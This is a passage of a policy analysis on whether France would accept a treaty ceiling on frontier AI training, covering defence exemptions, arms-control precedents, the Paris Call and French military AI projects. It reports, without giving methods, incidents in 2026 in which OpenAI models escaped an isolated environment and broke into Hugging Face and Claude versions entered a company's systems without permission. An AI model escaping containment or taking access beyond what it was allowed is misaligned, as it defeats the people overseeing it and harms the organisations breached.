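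Much of the more recent work falls near the edge of the June definition. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry 2026), based on an interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's deputy director for technical matters, mentions a command-and-control system called Arcadia, a robotic unit called Pendragon, and the use of Mistral's AI to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions. *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense* (Le Hénanff 2024), a parliamentary opinion on the 2025 defence budget, cited cyberdefence as a field where the forces already had concrete uses for AI. The table sorts this work by the wording of the definition. It relies on interpreting a single sentence, and some of the interpretations are debatable.

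| Work | Inside the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in missiles and combat aircraft | Yes | The AI is part of a weapon |
| Pendragon | Probably, if its robots fight or direct fire | Depends on how the unit uses them |
| Arcadia | Arguable | Commanders direct force with it, but the software itself applies none |
| Planning naval missions | Arguable | The same, one step further from the weapon |
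| Intelligence analysis | Probably not, unless it feeds directly into targeting | Produces information |
| Cyberdefence | Probably not | Protects networks, unless "force" extends to them |
| Drafting arms contracts | No | Office work |
| Training a large base model | No, on a plain reading | No weapon or other system contains the model yet |

Vautrin's account was broader. She said the decision was crucial for the forces' cybersecurity, for intelligence, for conducting operations and for preparing the forces. Most of these fall outside the definition or on its edge. A minister at an opening ceremony has no reason to be precise, but the gap suggests that the ministry would prefer a wide exception.

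The last row matters most for a restraint commitment. If France carried its June definition into a treaty, it would protect AI in drones and missiles, whose deployment a ceiling on training computation does not forbid, but not the large training runs that the ceiling does forbid. The ministry could argue that a base model trained for weapons is also covered, because it claims control of the whole life cycle from the design of the algorithms to deployment, but that reading is strained.

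The boundary is also moving. The DGA, the procurement arm, is rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). If language models are built into many weapon systems, the definition will cover far more than it does now. Even so, French negotiators would do better to ask for the AI Act's phrase, "military, defence or national security purposes", which also covers most of the uncertain rows in the table.

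### Why an exemption would suit Paris

France wants to be seen leading on AI safety, but it also wants its forces to be free to use AI as they choose. It pursued both aims in the autumn of 2026. According to Loupia, it held a UN Security Council session on AI in September. The defence council followed in October and the Paris Call in November. A treaty with a defence exemption would let a French president keep pursuing both without an obvious contradiction.

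The Council of Europe convention shows how little such a position can bind a government. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation, yet the text leaves it wide discretion. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified. In the meantime, signatories must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

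France would also not be alone. Eight governments backed its position in Brussels, and the United States and Britain signed a Council of Europe text that leaves out defence. At home, an exemption would give the armed forces ministry a reason not to oppose the treaty. It should also reassure the deputies who would vote on ratification, because they tend to raise strategic autonomy across subjects, as Pribetich (2026) did in a draft resolution on autonomous weapons (*Amendement N° AE19*).

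The exemption would do less for Mistral. If the treaty copied the AI Act and covered contractors, the company could train a model for the ministry above the ceiling. But if the treaty also copied the rule on dual-use systems, Mistral could not sell that model to civilian customers, who provide most of the money. Vogiatzoglou sees the same problem in the AI Act. A supplier that serves both markets might have to build two versions, and the one for national security alone might not be profitable. France could therefore be unable to afford a large military model even if the treaty allowed it to train one.

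That right would still have some value, because a government can find money in an emergency, and it is easier to fund work it has already reserved the right to do. But the right would not replace the new civilian models that the ministry now adapts.

### Rules on products and rights are a poor guide

The AI Act regulates which AI products companies may sell and how people may use them, and the Council of Europe convention protects rights. When France keeps its armed forces out of either, a Dutch company or a German citizen loses little. But governments would accept a ceiling on frontier AI only if they expected others to accept it too, and a French military model above the ceiling would worry them at least as much as a civilian one. The European texts are therefore good evidence that France would ask for a defence exemption, but almost no evidence of whether other governments would agree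 to one.

Both texts also exempt most research and development, civilian as well as military. The AI Act doesn't apply to work on a system or model before anyone puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Council of Europe convention has a similar clause. A limit on training compute would apply during development, so European negotiators have never had to decide whether to exempt armed forces from one.

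The official reasons for the AI Act's defence exclusion don't apply well to a treaty either. One is that national security remains each member state's own responsibility under EU law, which is an argument against regulation by Brussels but not against a treaty that France signs for itself. The other, also in Recital 24, is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. A treaty limiting frontier AI would be public international law, so the recital, taken literally, is a reason to settle military limits in such a treaty. The Council of Europe's drafters likewise wrote that leaving out national defence did not mean international law stopped covering it.

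A defender of the exemption view could answer that these reasons mattered less than the interest behind them. French diplomats insisted on an exclusion "at all costs" from an Act that mostly imposes tests, documents and restrictions on use. They would be unlikely to insist less if the ministry stood to lose a whole class of models. This is a convincing argument that France would demand an exemption. But the other parties would also resist harder, because they would lose more by exempting France from a ceiling than from the Act's requirements.

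### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms control offers a different precedent. France is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, took effect in 1997, and bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The convention does not exempt armed forces, because their weapons are its subject. Inspectors visit both military and industrial sites, and a party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, though the host may shield sensitive equipment from view. No party demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

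The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some military work. A party may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, so its forces can test masks and antidotes. An equivalent AI treaty would allow a small, declared amount of training above the ceiling, perhaps to study attacks by more capable systems. France could present that at home as a defence exemption, although it would be far narrower than the AI Act's military exclusion.

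The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that France can accept a ban on a weapon, with inspectors, and ask for no general exemption. It is weaker evidence about AI. Chemical weapons do little against well-protected troops, and France had nuclear weapons to deter attack, so it could do without chemical weapons. By contrast, French ministers have spent two years telling the forces that AI is indispensable. The United States and Russia, which held by far the largest chemical stocks, also joined the convention.

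The treaty also defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A factory may make a toxic chemical for plastics but not for shells. General-purpose AI models are hard to sort this way, because the same model can draft a contract and help plan a strike. A limit on computation avoids this problem because it applies whatever the purpose, so it would cover the armed forces unless the agreement exempted them.

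French officials would care how the other governments described the agreement. If those governments presented it as technology regulation, France could point to the AI Act and treat the exclusion of defence as normal practice. A treaty presented as arms control would mainly concern armed forces, so France would have to explain why its own should be left out.

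## The case that France would accept limits

In the autumn of 2026, France asked for more international control of frontier AI than the United States would agree to. This is the main evidence that France might accept limits, but the strongest argument is military. France is already behind the leaders, so refusing a treaty would not preserve parity. A strict treaty such as the MIRI draft would let French forces keep the models they already adapt and make it illegal for American and Chinese laboratories to train better ones. A French planner who expects the gap to widen every year without a treaty could reasonably prefer the treaty.

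This argument only works if the treaty binds the other major powers in practice. Russia in particular would have to accept the ceiling or lose access to the chips it would need to exceed it. Otherwise French forces would give up new models while the adversary they worry about most kept training them. No French official appears to have made this argument in public. Officials have asked for tests, incident reports and an international body, but how close these come to a limit is debatable.

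### The Security Council and an international body

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, OpenAI models had escaped an environment isolated from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that Barrot described as Franco-American. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every such incident, and summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He called the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which would take time but was "irréversible".

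Paris might find a limit under the Security Council easier to accept than one run by Washington and Beijing, though Barrot did not propose a limit. France has a veto in the Council but would not have one under the MIRI draft. When France negotiated the AI Act in Brussels, it treated AI as a product and kept defence out. The Council deals with threats to peace, where the line between civilian and military matters less. It can also bind every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists.

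Macron called for a new international organisation the same month, when he received Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée. According to the Bulgarian news site Taralej, he wanted it to reduce the risk of a few companies or countries controlling the most powerful models. But such a body could spread frontier AI to more countries, including France, and might not restrain anyone. That would fit Macron's demand for a European frontier model better than limits would.

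He later made more specific proposals in his December interview with Politico. According to Kommersant, he proposed requirements for developers, independent tests before release, and common safety standards to discuss with the United States and China. He also wanted companies to answer for systemic risks. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian weekly, adds that he asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

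In mid-November Macron said that AI should be audited and certified in advance, roughly as toys are, the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported. He wants independent testers, which is stricter than the EU rules for toys. Toymakers can usually check their own products against European standards, and need an outside laboratory mainly where the standards don't cover a toy. Certification also implies that someone can refuse a certificate, which would keep a model off the market.

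A rule requiring a certificate before a model is sold could suit the armed forces well, because it would not apply to the ministry's own models. France could therefore accept it without asking for a defence exemption. The rule would affect the ministry only indirectly, if a failed test stopped Mistral from selling a model that the forces wanted to adapt.

### The G7 testing group

France also used its 2026 G7 presidency to seek more practical cooperation on AI. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, held two ministerial meetings in September and October. She wanted the G7 governments to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. As a deputy, she had written the 2024 parliamentary opinion on the defence budget, so she knew the military side of AI.

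She told the French Senate that the effort had failed because Washington wanted to follow its own approach, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report. The Americans would not join a statement with the other six and asked to wait for the results of their own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the French proposal vaguely defined and worried about needless bureaucracy. He pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he said brings government and industry together.

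After technology ministers met virtually on 20 October, France published its own summary, which the other governments had not approved as a joint statement. It mentioned closer coordination on risks, shared data on incidents and a possible high-level group. Le Hénanff planned to resume the talks in December and to pursue the idea in Europe with Inria, the public computing research institute, and INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI.

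The attempt is better evidence than a speech that France would accept limits, because a minister worked on it for months and the group would presumably have tested French models too. But it would have placed very little burden on the armed forces. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps to run INESIA, so the French side of any testing would have involved people who already protect military secrets. Because the Americans refused, France also avoided a harder negotiation over what should happen to a model that fails.

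### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

Macron got a looser agreement, the Paris Call, on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part in person or by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from eight countries besides France, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The French presidency said the Paris Call was the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Companies had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, which the Paris Call cites.

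The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil-society organisations, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, and Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute. The number of governments soon grew to nine, as the list that the Dutch government published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. That list leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI, and all the civil-society organisations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Nor did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

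The text has three commitments:

| Commitment | What governments promise | What developers promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with non-sensitive results published | The same, jointly with governments and researchers |
| Responsibility | Recognition that the law must clarify who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks; support for outside testing where appropriate; the means to shut models down |
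| Information sharing | Early warning of serious incidents; confidential channels for whistleblowers | Early warning of serious incidents |

The evaluation framework is to cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over a model. All signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That wording suits a government that values strategic autonomy, since French authorities would decide which standards apply in France.

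The closest thing to a limit is the developers' promise, which Mistral signed, to build mechanisms for stopping the operation of their models, "including during training and internal use". Most rules about release don't cover what happens inside a laboratory before a model goes on sale. A government that later wanted a pause could ask companies to use mechanisms they had already agreed to build.

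But the companies promise only to have the mechanisms. The text sets no capability or test result at which they must use them, and leaves that decision to each developer. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it can't apply to copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, and Mistral publishes many of its models as open weights. The same wording probably protects the ministry from Mistral switching off a model that the forces run on their own machines.

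### No ceiling and no mention of armed forces

The Paris Call sets no ceiling on computation, forbids no capability and requires no pause. Stanciuc noted that the signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk, and reported that the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, had criticised the declaration because it "lacks teeth". CeSIA had helped to organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, meaning uses and behaviours that no developer could allow, but the Paris Call sets none.

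Criticism of the commitments is fair. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how far they would work without the two countries that lead in AI. Developers will support outside tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company that already allows some testing may not have to change anything.

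The Canadian version of the text calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version on the French presidency's site, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also includes verification, as does the Dutch one. The difference may matter later because any serious limit would need verification. But the signatories don't explain what they would verify or who would do it.

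They also do not mention armed forces, defence or national security, either to include or exclude them. This omission is weak evidence of whether France would accept limits on military AI, because the armed forces ministry had no reason to ask for an exclusion. The Paris Call is voluntary, only companies signed it as developers, and the signatories will publish only "non-sensitive" findings. Someone who expects France to accept limits could still point out that French diplomats insisted on excluding defence from the AI Act and accepted the same exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention, but hosted this text without one.

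### The end of French nuclear testing

The best precedent for French military restraint is in nuclear weapons, where France guards its independence most closely. President François Mitterrand suspended nuclear tests in 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed them in 1995 despite protests around the world, and France exploded six more devices in the Pacific, the last on 27 January 1996. Chirac then ended testing for good. France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it opened in September 1996, ratified it in April 1998 on the same day as Britain, and dismantled its Pacific test site.

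It could do this because the atomic energy commission had a replacement for test explosions. The commission used data from past explosions, including the final test series, to check computer models of how a warhead works. It has since added an X-ray machine in Burgundy that photographs materials as they implode, and a very large laser near Bordeaux that recreates some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear explosion. France has put two new warheads into service since 1996 without exploding either. Both are based on designs whose principle it tested in the final series.

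The test ban precedent shows that a French government can permanently give up a military activity it has called vital, without a defence exemption. France has respected the treaty for thirty years, although it is not yet in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The other recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the end of July 1996, so France could get most of what it wanted from the treaty without it taking legal effect.

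The military argument for accepting an AI ceiling is similar. Simulation, using data from past explosions, let France maintain its warheads without further tests. If the armed forces could likewise do their work by adapting existing models, they would lose little by giving up new training runs.

This comparison has several problems. The test ban forbids a way of checking weapons, and France kept its warheads and went on designing new ones. A ceiling on training would forbid making the model itself. A closer match is France's decision in 1996 to stop producing uranium and plutonium for bombs, after which it dismantled the plants. But France already had enough of both, and neither goes out of date the way an AI model does. If a rival trained a better model secretly, or outside the treaty, French models would lose much of their value.

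France had also finished catching up by 1996. It had carried out about 200 tests over 36 years and could reasonably think it had learned what it needed. When it stayed out of the 1963 treaty, it had tested its first bomb only three years earlier, and it went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. France's position in frontier AI is much closer to its nuclear position in 1963 than to that of 1996. The precedent supports the view that France accepts limits once it has what it needs, but it is also decent evidence that France refuses them while it is behind.

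Verification differs too, because seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away without anyone entering a French site, whereas a training run produces no such signal. A strict ceiling would also affect the warhead simulations that replaced nuclear testing. The atomic energy commission runs them on supercomputers, some of which use the kind of Nvidia processors that train AI. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to monitor these machines, on which French deterrence now depends. A negotiator who presented the test ban as a model for AI would have to address this.

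### Testing a model and giving one up

The main objection to this evidence is that France has asked for tests, and a country can test every model it builds without giving up any of them. Macron's post after the November meeting, reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), did not ask anyone to stop development. It listed three priorities: independent and public assessment of risks, better sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers. The Paris Call's introduction presents safety as the foundation for wider adoption of AI, which is an industrial aim.

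France also has an interest in tests. Most frontier models are American or Chinese, so tests would fall mainly on foreign companies, and France would learn things about their models that it can't easily learn now. In the same Politico interview in which he called for tests, Macron said of his reliance on chip suppliers, "I want to live in a world where I don't depend on anybody", according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*. That aim gives him good reasons to want other countries' models tested, but fewer to accept a limit on French ones.

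France's absence from the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models doesn't add much to the objection. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against treating a missing signature as opposition in principle. France held its own meeting at the Security Council two days after the call's launch, and may have preferred its own initiative. In November it signed a text that lists the call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Unlike the call, however, that text doesn't mention capability thresholds.

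The objection goes too far if it implies that testing is irrelevant, because governments can't enforce a limit on capability without agreed ways to measure it, a means of reporting breaches and testers whom several countries trust. France has worked for all three. Macron has also backed authorisation as well as testing. UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children* reports that he promoted a declaration at the Paris Peace Forum under which, by his account, no AI system should reach children without testing, assessment and authorisation. That rule concerns who may use a product, however, and a model judged unsuitable for children might still be fine for soldiers.

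In 2023 France wanted lighter rules on large models, but by 2026 its president wanted independent tests of them before release. The incidents of summer 2026 seem to explain much of this change, since Barrot gives them as the reason for going to the Security Council. If a few break-ins moved France this far, a serious accident might move it further, perhaps to accept a temporary pause, though a permanent ceiling would be a much larger step.

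Judging by its diplomacy, France is fairly likely to accept binding rules on testing and incident reports. If those rules applied when a model was released, France would probably not insist on much special treatment for its armed forces. Its diplomacy is only weak evidence that it would accept a ceiling on frontier AI. The evidence would be much stronger if a French minister named a test result that should stop a model from being trained, and agreed that the rule would apply to Mistral.

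### Who comes after Macron

Macron leaves office in May 2027, and a new president could drop his proposals without breaking any legal obligation. Macron's call for an international body had support on the left. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of La France insoumise and a three-time presidential candidate, said it matched proposals already under discussion elsewhere, as Taralej reported. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, suggested meetings of experts and heads of state modelled on the UN climate conferences. He also wanted a French public body to test AI systems before they go on sale and identify those that pose a high risk.

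Neither man was talking about a ceiling or military AI. Faure's public body would answer to the French state, so it raises no sovereignty problem. Mélenchon's support may help a treaty less than it appears. In his 2022 programme he promised to take France out of NATO's integrated command and later out of the alliance, mainly to gain independence from Washington. He might well like a UN body but reject a treaty that gave the United States a veto over French research.

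The right's position is harder to predict. A president from the Rassemblement national would probably start by favouring the technological independence in defence that the party's deputies have called for. Although the party distrusts supranational rules, it could still accept a treaty between sovereign states, especially one that restrained American and Chinese companies.

Some pressure also comes from outside the parties. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the campaign group Pause IA announced a march in Paris for 14 November to demand an international treaty that would stop the race to develop AI. The organisers planned to walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one, presumably because they think those two governments must move first. A French candidate could endorse the demand with little political risk, since France would not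 have to do anything until Washington and Beijing agreed.

The next French president may have to take a position soon. Libnanews reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a main focus when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

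## Whether French military uses need frontier models

Most of the AI systems that French forces use or are building rely on models that other organisations have already published, or on models small enough to fit in a vehicle or a drone. The case for refusing limits assumes that a country masters military AI by building it at the frontier, and these systems give that assumption little support. Cyber operations are the clearest exception, and planning with AI agents may become another.

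Some military tasks need a model of a certain quality, while others need one that matches an opponent's. Translation from Russian is the first kind, because a translation is no worse if Russia has a better translator. Network defence is the second, because an attacker may break in if their model finds a flaw that the defender's model missed. A cap on training would therefore do little harm to translation, but its effect on network defence would depend on whether the attacker also complied.

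### Office work

The ministry's general assistant, GenIAl.intradef, opened to staff in December 2024 and passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). It answers questions, summarises and translates documents, transcribes recordings and extracts text from images, as the Ministère des Armées announced. A data and AI centre inside the ministry built it to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors, and it runs on the forces' own servers.

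The models behind it are open-weight, and the centre regularly replaces them with newer ones. It also offers a chatbot adapted to the ministry's vocabulary, presumably by fine-tuning. Olivier Aguillon, an officer in the defence staff's AI laboratory, said the aim was to free time for the stages of staff work that need more thought, according to the Bibliothèque des initiatives de la fonction publique, a government collection of public-service projects. He evidently expects officers to keep doing the difficult part themselves.

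Published models could do all this by 2024, so a ceiling would not remove any of these functions. It would end the supply of larger open-weight models from which the centre picks replacements, so the assistant would improve more slowly, through better fine-tuning and data. Most of its users would probably not mind much.

### Arcadia

Arcadia is the planned French answer to Maven, the system that the American company Palantir built for US forces and that NATO adopted in spring 2025. The ministry launched it in 2025. Boursorama's *IA de défense*, an AFP report from October 2026, describes three layers:

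- **A cloud**, with large data centres in France and smaller servers that fit in a command post, a ship or even a vehicle.
- **The data**, such as satellite images, intercepted signals and maps. A platform called Artemis IA, which military intelligence has used since 2023, brings these together.
- **The applications**, which include a shared picture of the operation, video and targeting.

A consortium of Mistral, Thales, Safran.AI and Airbus is developing a military software system, according to senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*. A military source quoted by Boursorama compared it to Apple's iOS, a common system for which companies write applications. Deployment should start at the end of 2027 with messaging and file sharing, and logistics and targeting will come later. The first version will therefore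 need very little AI, and the ministry could replace any model the system later uses without rebuilding the rest.

The forward servers also limit how large that model can be. The forces expect to lose their connection often, because of jamming or because they choose not to transmit, so these servers have to work alone. Mistral's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing each one in a byte would take a terabyte, the memory of thirteen Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. A large ship could carry such a machine, but it would be hard to power and cool in a vehicle.

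The MIRI draft's monitoring rule would also apply to any command post with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips. This rule could be more of a nuisance for Arcadia than the ceiling on training.

Poor data seems to be a bigger problem for the ministry than weak models. AMIAD told the senators that it still gathers much of its data by hand, and that staff sometimes travel to a unit to fetch it. Recordings from drone training flights are often erased. Le Gleut and colleagues also cite the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which several sources blamed on targeting errors by Maven. They use the case to warn about wrong or outdated databases, without taking a view on who was responsible. A more capable model might flag an entry that looks out of date, but keeping the database current would be more reliable.

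### Pendragon and embedded AI

Pendragon is the French project that comes closest to a fighting force run by AI. The army's future combat command and AMIAD want a first robotic combat unit by 2027, with about twenty ground and air vehicles that cooperate autonomously. The work includes swarm flight and navigation by terrain recognition when satellite navigation fails. According to AMIAD's answers to the senators, an autonomous "tactical reasoning" function would direct the robots, revise its plan in real time and propose tactics not found in current French doctrine. The ministry has funded the experiments, but nobody has decided how to pay for wider use after 2027.

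Tactical reasoning is the part of Pendragon most likely to benefit from a better model. Thierry lists steering the unit among the uses of Mistral's AI, so a language model may already do some of it. But the robots have to work under jamming, so they must carry the model with them. AMIAD named computing power, energy and heat as the constraints on any onboard AI, so Pendragon needs the best model small enough to run within those limits.

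The limits are tighter still for weapons. AMIAD and the army are working on Proteus, an anti-drone system whose current version is a 20 mm gun mounted on a vehicle. AI lets it follow several targets at once and helps the gunner aim. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* reports an estimate by GICAT, the trade body for land defence companies, that some attack drones now fly at 400 km/h and strike 30 to 45 seconds after appearing on the horizon. The gun needs a model that can tell a drone from a bird at once without a remote server, and general knowledge would be of no use for this task.

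Drone warfare also rewards fast adaptation. Le Gleut and colleagues estimate that the enemy takes six weeks on average to counter a new technique in Ukraine. To keep up, an army has to constantly retrain small models on new recordings from the front. The MIRI draft would not affect most of this retraining, since it requires no report or approval below 10^22 FLOP.

But a model that takes little computation to run can still take a lot to train. Rondepierre described to the deputies in January 2025 how an algorithm could learn air combat by playing against a machine in a simulator, and compared this with programs that play Go, according to the Assemblée nationale record. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in 2017, took more than 10^23 operations to train, by OpenAI's later estimate. A French combat program might need much less. If it needed as much, the MIRI draft would allow the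 training only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, who would be examining a French fighter's tactics.

### What Mistral supplies

Lecornu announced in January 2025 that the forces intended to use Mistral's products. In March AMIAD and the company signed a memorandum stating their intent to build closer strategic ties, according to the Ministère des Armées. The contract followed on 16 December 2025, and the ministry made it public on 8 January 2026. It is a three-year framework agreement, managed by AMIAD, that sets the terms for the ministry's later orders, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026).

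The contract makes Mistral's models available to all the armed forces, directorates and services of the ministry. It also covers three public bodies: the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office ONERA, and Shom, the navy's hydrographic service. The atomic energy commission designs France's nuclear warheads, but nobody has said that it uses the models for that work.

Mistral says its products will run on French infrastructure and it will adapt its models using the forces' data. The Insider, citing the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle, lists transcription, translation, document analysis and improvements to the ministry's own models as possible uses. AMIAD and Mistral also do joint research on robotics, embedded systems, and models that handle both images and text, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

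The price is secret, and LeMagIT reported that the ministry and the company have also not said whether Mistral's proprietary models will be added to GenIAl.intradef. Other figures give a rough idea of the scale of Mistral's defence business. Its partnership with Luxembourg's army covers two contracts worth €44 million over five years. Defence brings in 10 to 15% of the company's revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). If that share held and Mistral reached the €1 billion in revenue it expects for 2026, all its defence customers together would pay it €100 million to €150 million, compared with the €3 billion it raised from investors in September 2026 alone.

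The choice of Mistral is evidence about what the forces need, because the ministry seems to have valued control over its supplier more than top performance. Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) noted that the most advanced models are all American or Chinese. Rondepierre told the deputies that Mistral was chosen for its French roots and its internationally recognised skills. Mistral also lets its customers decide how to use what they buy. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", after Anthropic had tried to stop the US government using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

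The ministry may never have had the option of buying a frontier model, though. An American company might have refused to install its best model on a classified French machine, or Washington might have blocked the installation. The forces also generally keep non-European software away from sensitive work. The contract shows only that the ministry found a model below the frontier useful enough to buy.

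Mistral has other military customers, including Singapore's armed forces. In May 2026 it announced a five-year partnership with Airbus that covers Airbus's defence business.

### Helsing and vision-language-action models

On 10 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, Mistral and Helsing announced they would jointly develop vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into actions for a machine. Helsing (2025) said the models would let defence systems understand their surroundings, communicate naturally with operators and help them decide faster. Helsing already had strike drones in Ukraine and worked on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter, while Mistral contributed its general models.

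Such a model usually works in a loop. An image encoder cuts each camera frame into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers, the same form a language model uses for words. The language model processes these together with an instruction, such as to follow a road and report any vehicles, and predicts the next action the way a chatbot predicts the next word. In some designs the action is a code for a small turn or change of speed, and in others an additional component produces a smooth path. The machine moves, the camera takes another frame, and the loop repeats, often several times a second.

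Developers usually build a model for controlling a machine from one already trained on text and pictures from the internet. They fine-tune it on recordings of a machine at work, each paired with the actions the machine took. The general training lets a drone recognise a kind of vehicle that never appeared in those recordings.

OpenVLA, an open research model for robot arms from 2024, has seven billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4. It was trained on about 970,000 recorded demonstrations and did better in its developers' tests than a Google model with 55 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took 64 Nvidia A100 chips two weeks, which comes to at most about 2×10^22 FLOP, since real training never runs at full speed. A comparable model for a drone would therefore be close to the threshold at which the MIRI draft begins to require foreign approval. It would use only about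 a fifth of the compute the draft allows for fine-tuning, so for this kind of weapon the approval threshold matters more than the ceiling.

It is not clear what the partnership has produced. In April 2026, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) still described the aims in much the same words as the original announcement and named no product. This is only weak evidence that no product exists, because arms companies often have reasons not to disclose what they have delivered.

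### Which model each use needs

The table sorts the uses by the model they seem to require. "Mid-size" means a model that runs on one ordinary server. The ministry doesn't publish which models it uses, so the middle column is an inference from the task and where the system has to work.

| Use | Model it seems to need | Effect of a ceiling such as the MIRI draft's |
|---|---|---|
| GenIAl.intradef | Existing open-weight models, adapted | Fewer and smaller replacements |
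| Drafting arms contracts | Fine-tuned mid-size | Little |
| Arcadia, first services | Almost none | None |
| Arcadia, targeting and logistics | Specialised image models and fine-tuned mid-size | Little |
| Anti-drone guns, sights, drone guidance | Small embedded | None directly |
| Vision-language-action models | Small or mid-size, on an existing base model | Fine-tuning might need approval |
| Pendragon's tactical reasoning | Small or mid-size, carried with the unit | Slower progress |
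| Naval mission planning | Fine-tuned mid-size now, perhaps frontier later | Possibly serious |
| Intelligence analysis | Small models to sort, the best available for hard cases | Moderate |
| Cyber operations | At or near the frontier | Serious, if opponents are free of it |

The list of projects is good evidence of what a limit on frontier AI would interrupt today, but much weaker evidence of what it would prevent in 2030. The forces designed these projects around models they could obtain, and an army that has only mid-size models will naturally choose projects those models can handle. Nobody in the ministry could have planned in 2024 for abilities that models first showed in 2026.

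Small models also depend on large ones more than the table suggests. A developer can use a large model to write or label the examples from which a small one learns, and this is often the cheapest way to improve the small one. Mensch said in May 2026 that Mistral was now working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all intellectual work. He argued that the most intelligent system possible would have the greatest effect on businesses once Mistral had adapted it. By the same reasoning, a more intelligent base model would be more useful in a drone once adapted. If base models stopped improving, embedded ones would still improve for a while, because their developers have not yet made full use of the large models that already exist.

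### Where the best model may matter

In cyber operations the attacker and the defender work on the same software, so the value of each side's model depends on how much better it is than the other's. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that frontier models can get into a real company's systems. In May, AFP described Anthropic's Mythos as supposedly extremely powerful at finding and exploiting security holes, and reported that major European banks had no access to it. According to Boursorama, American developers restrict the public versions of their strongest models because of this risk. None of this shows how much worse a weaker model would have done, which is what a French planner would most want to know.

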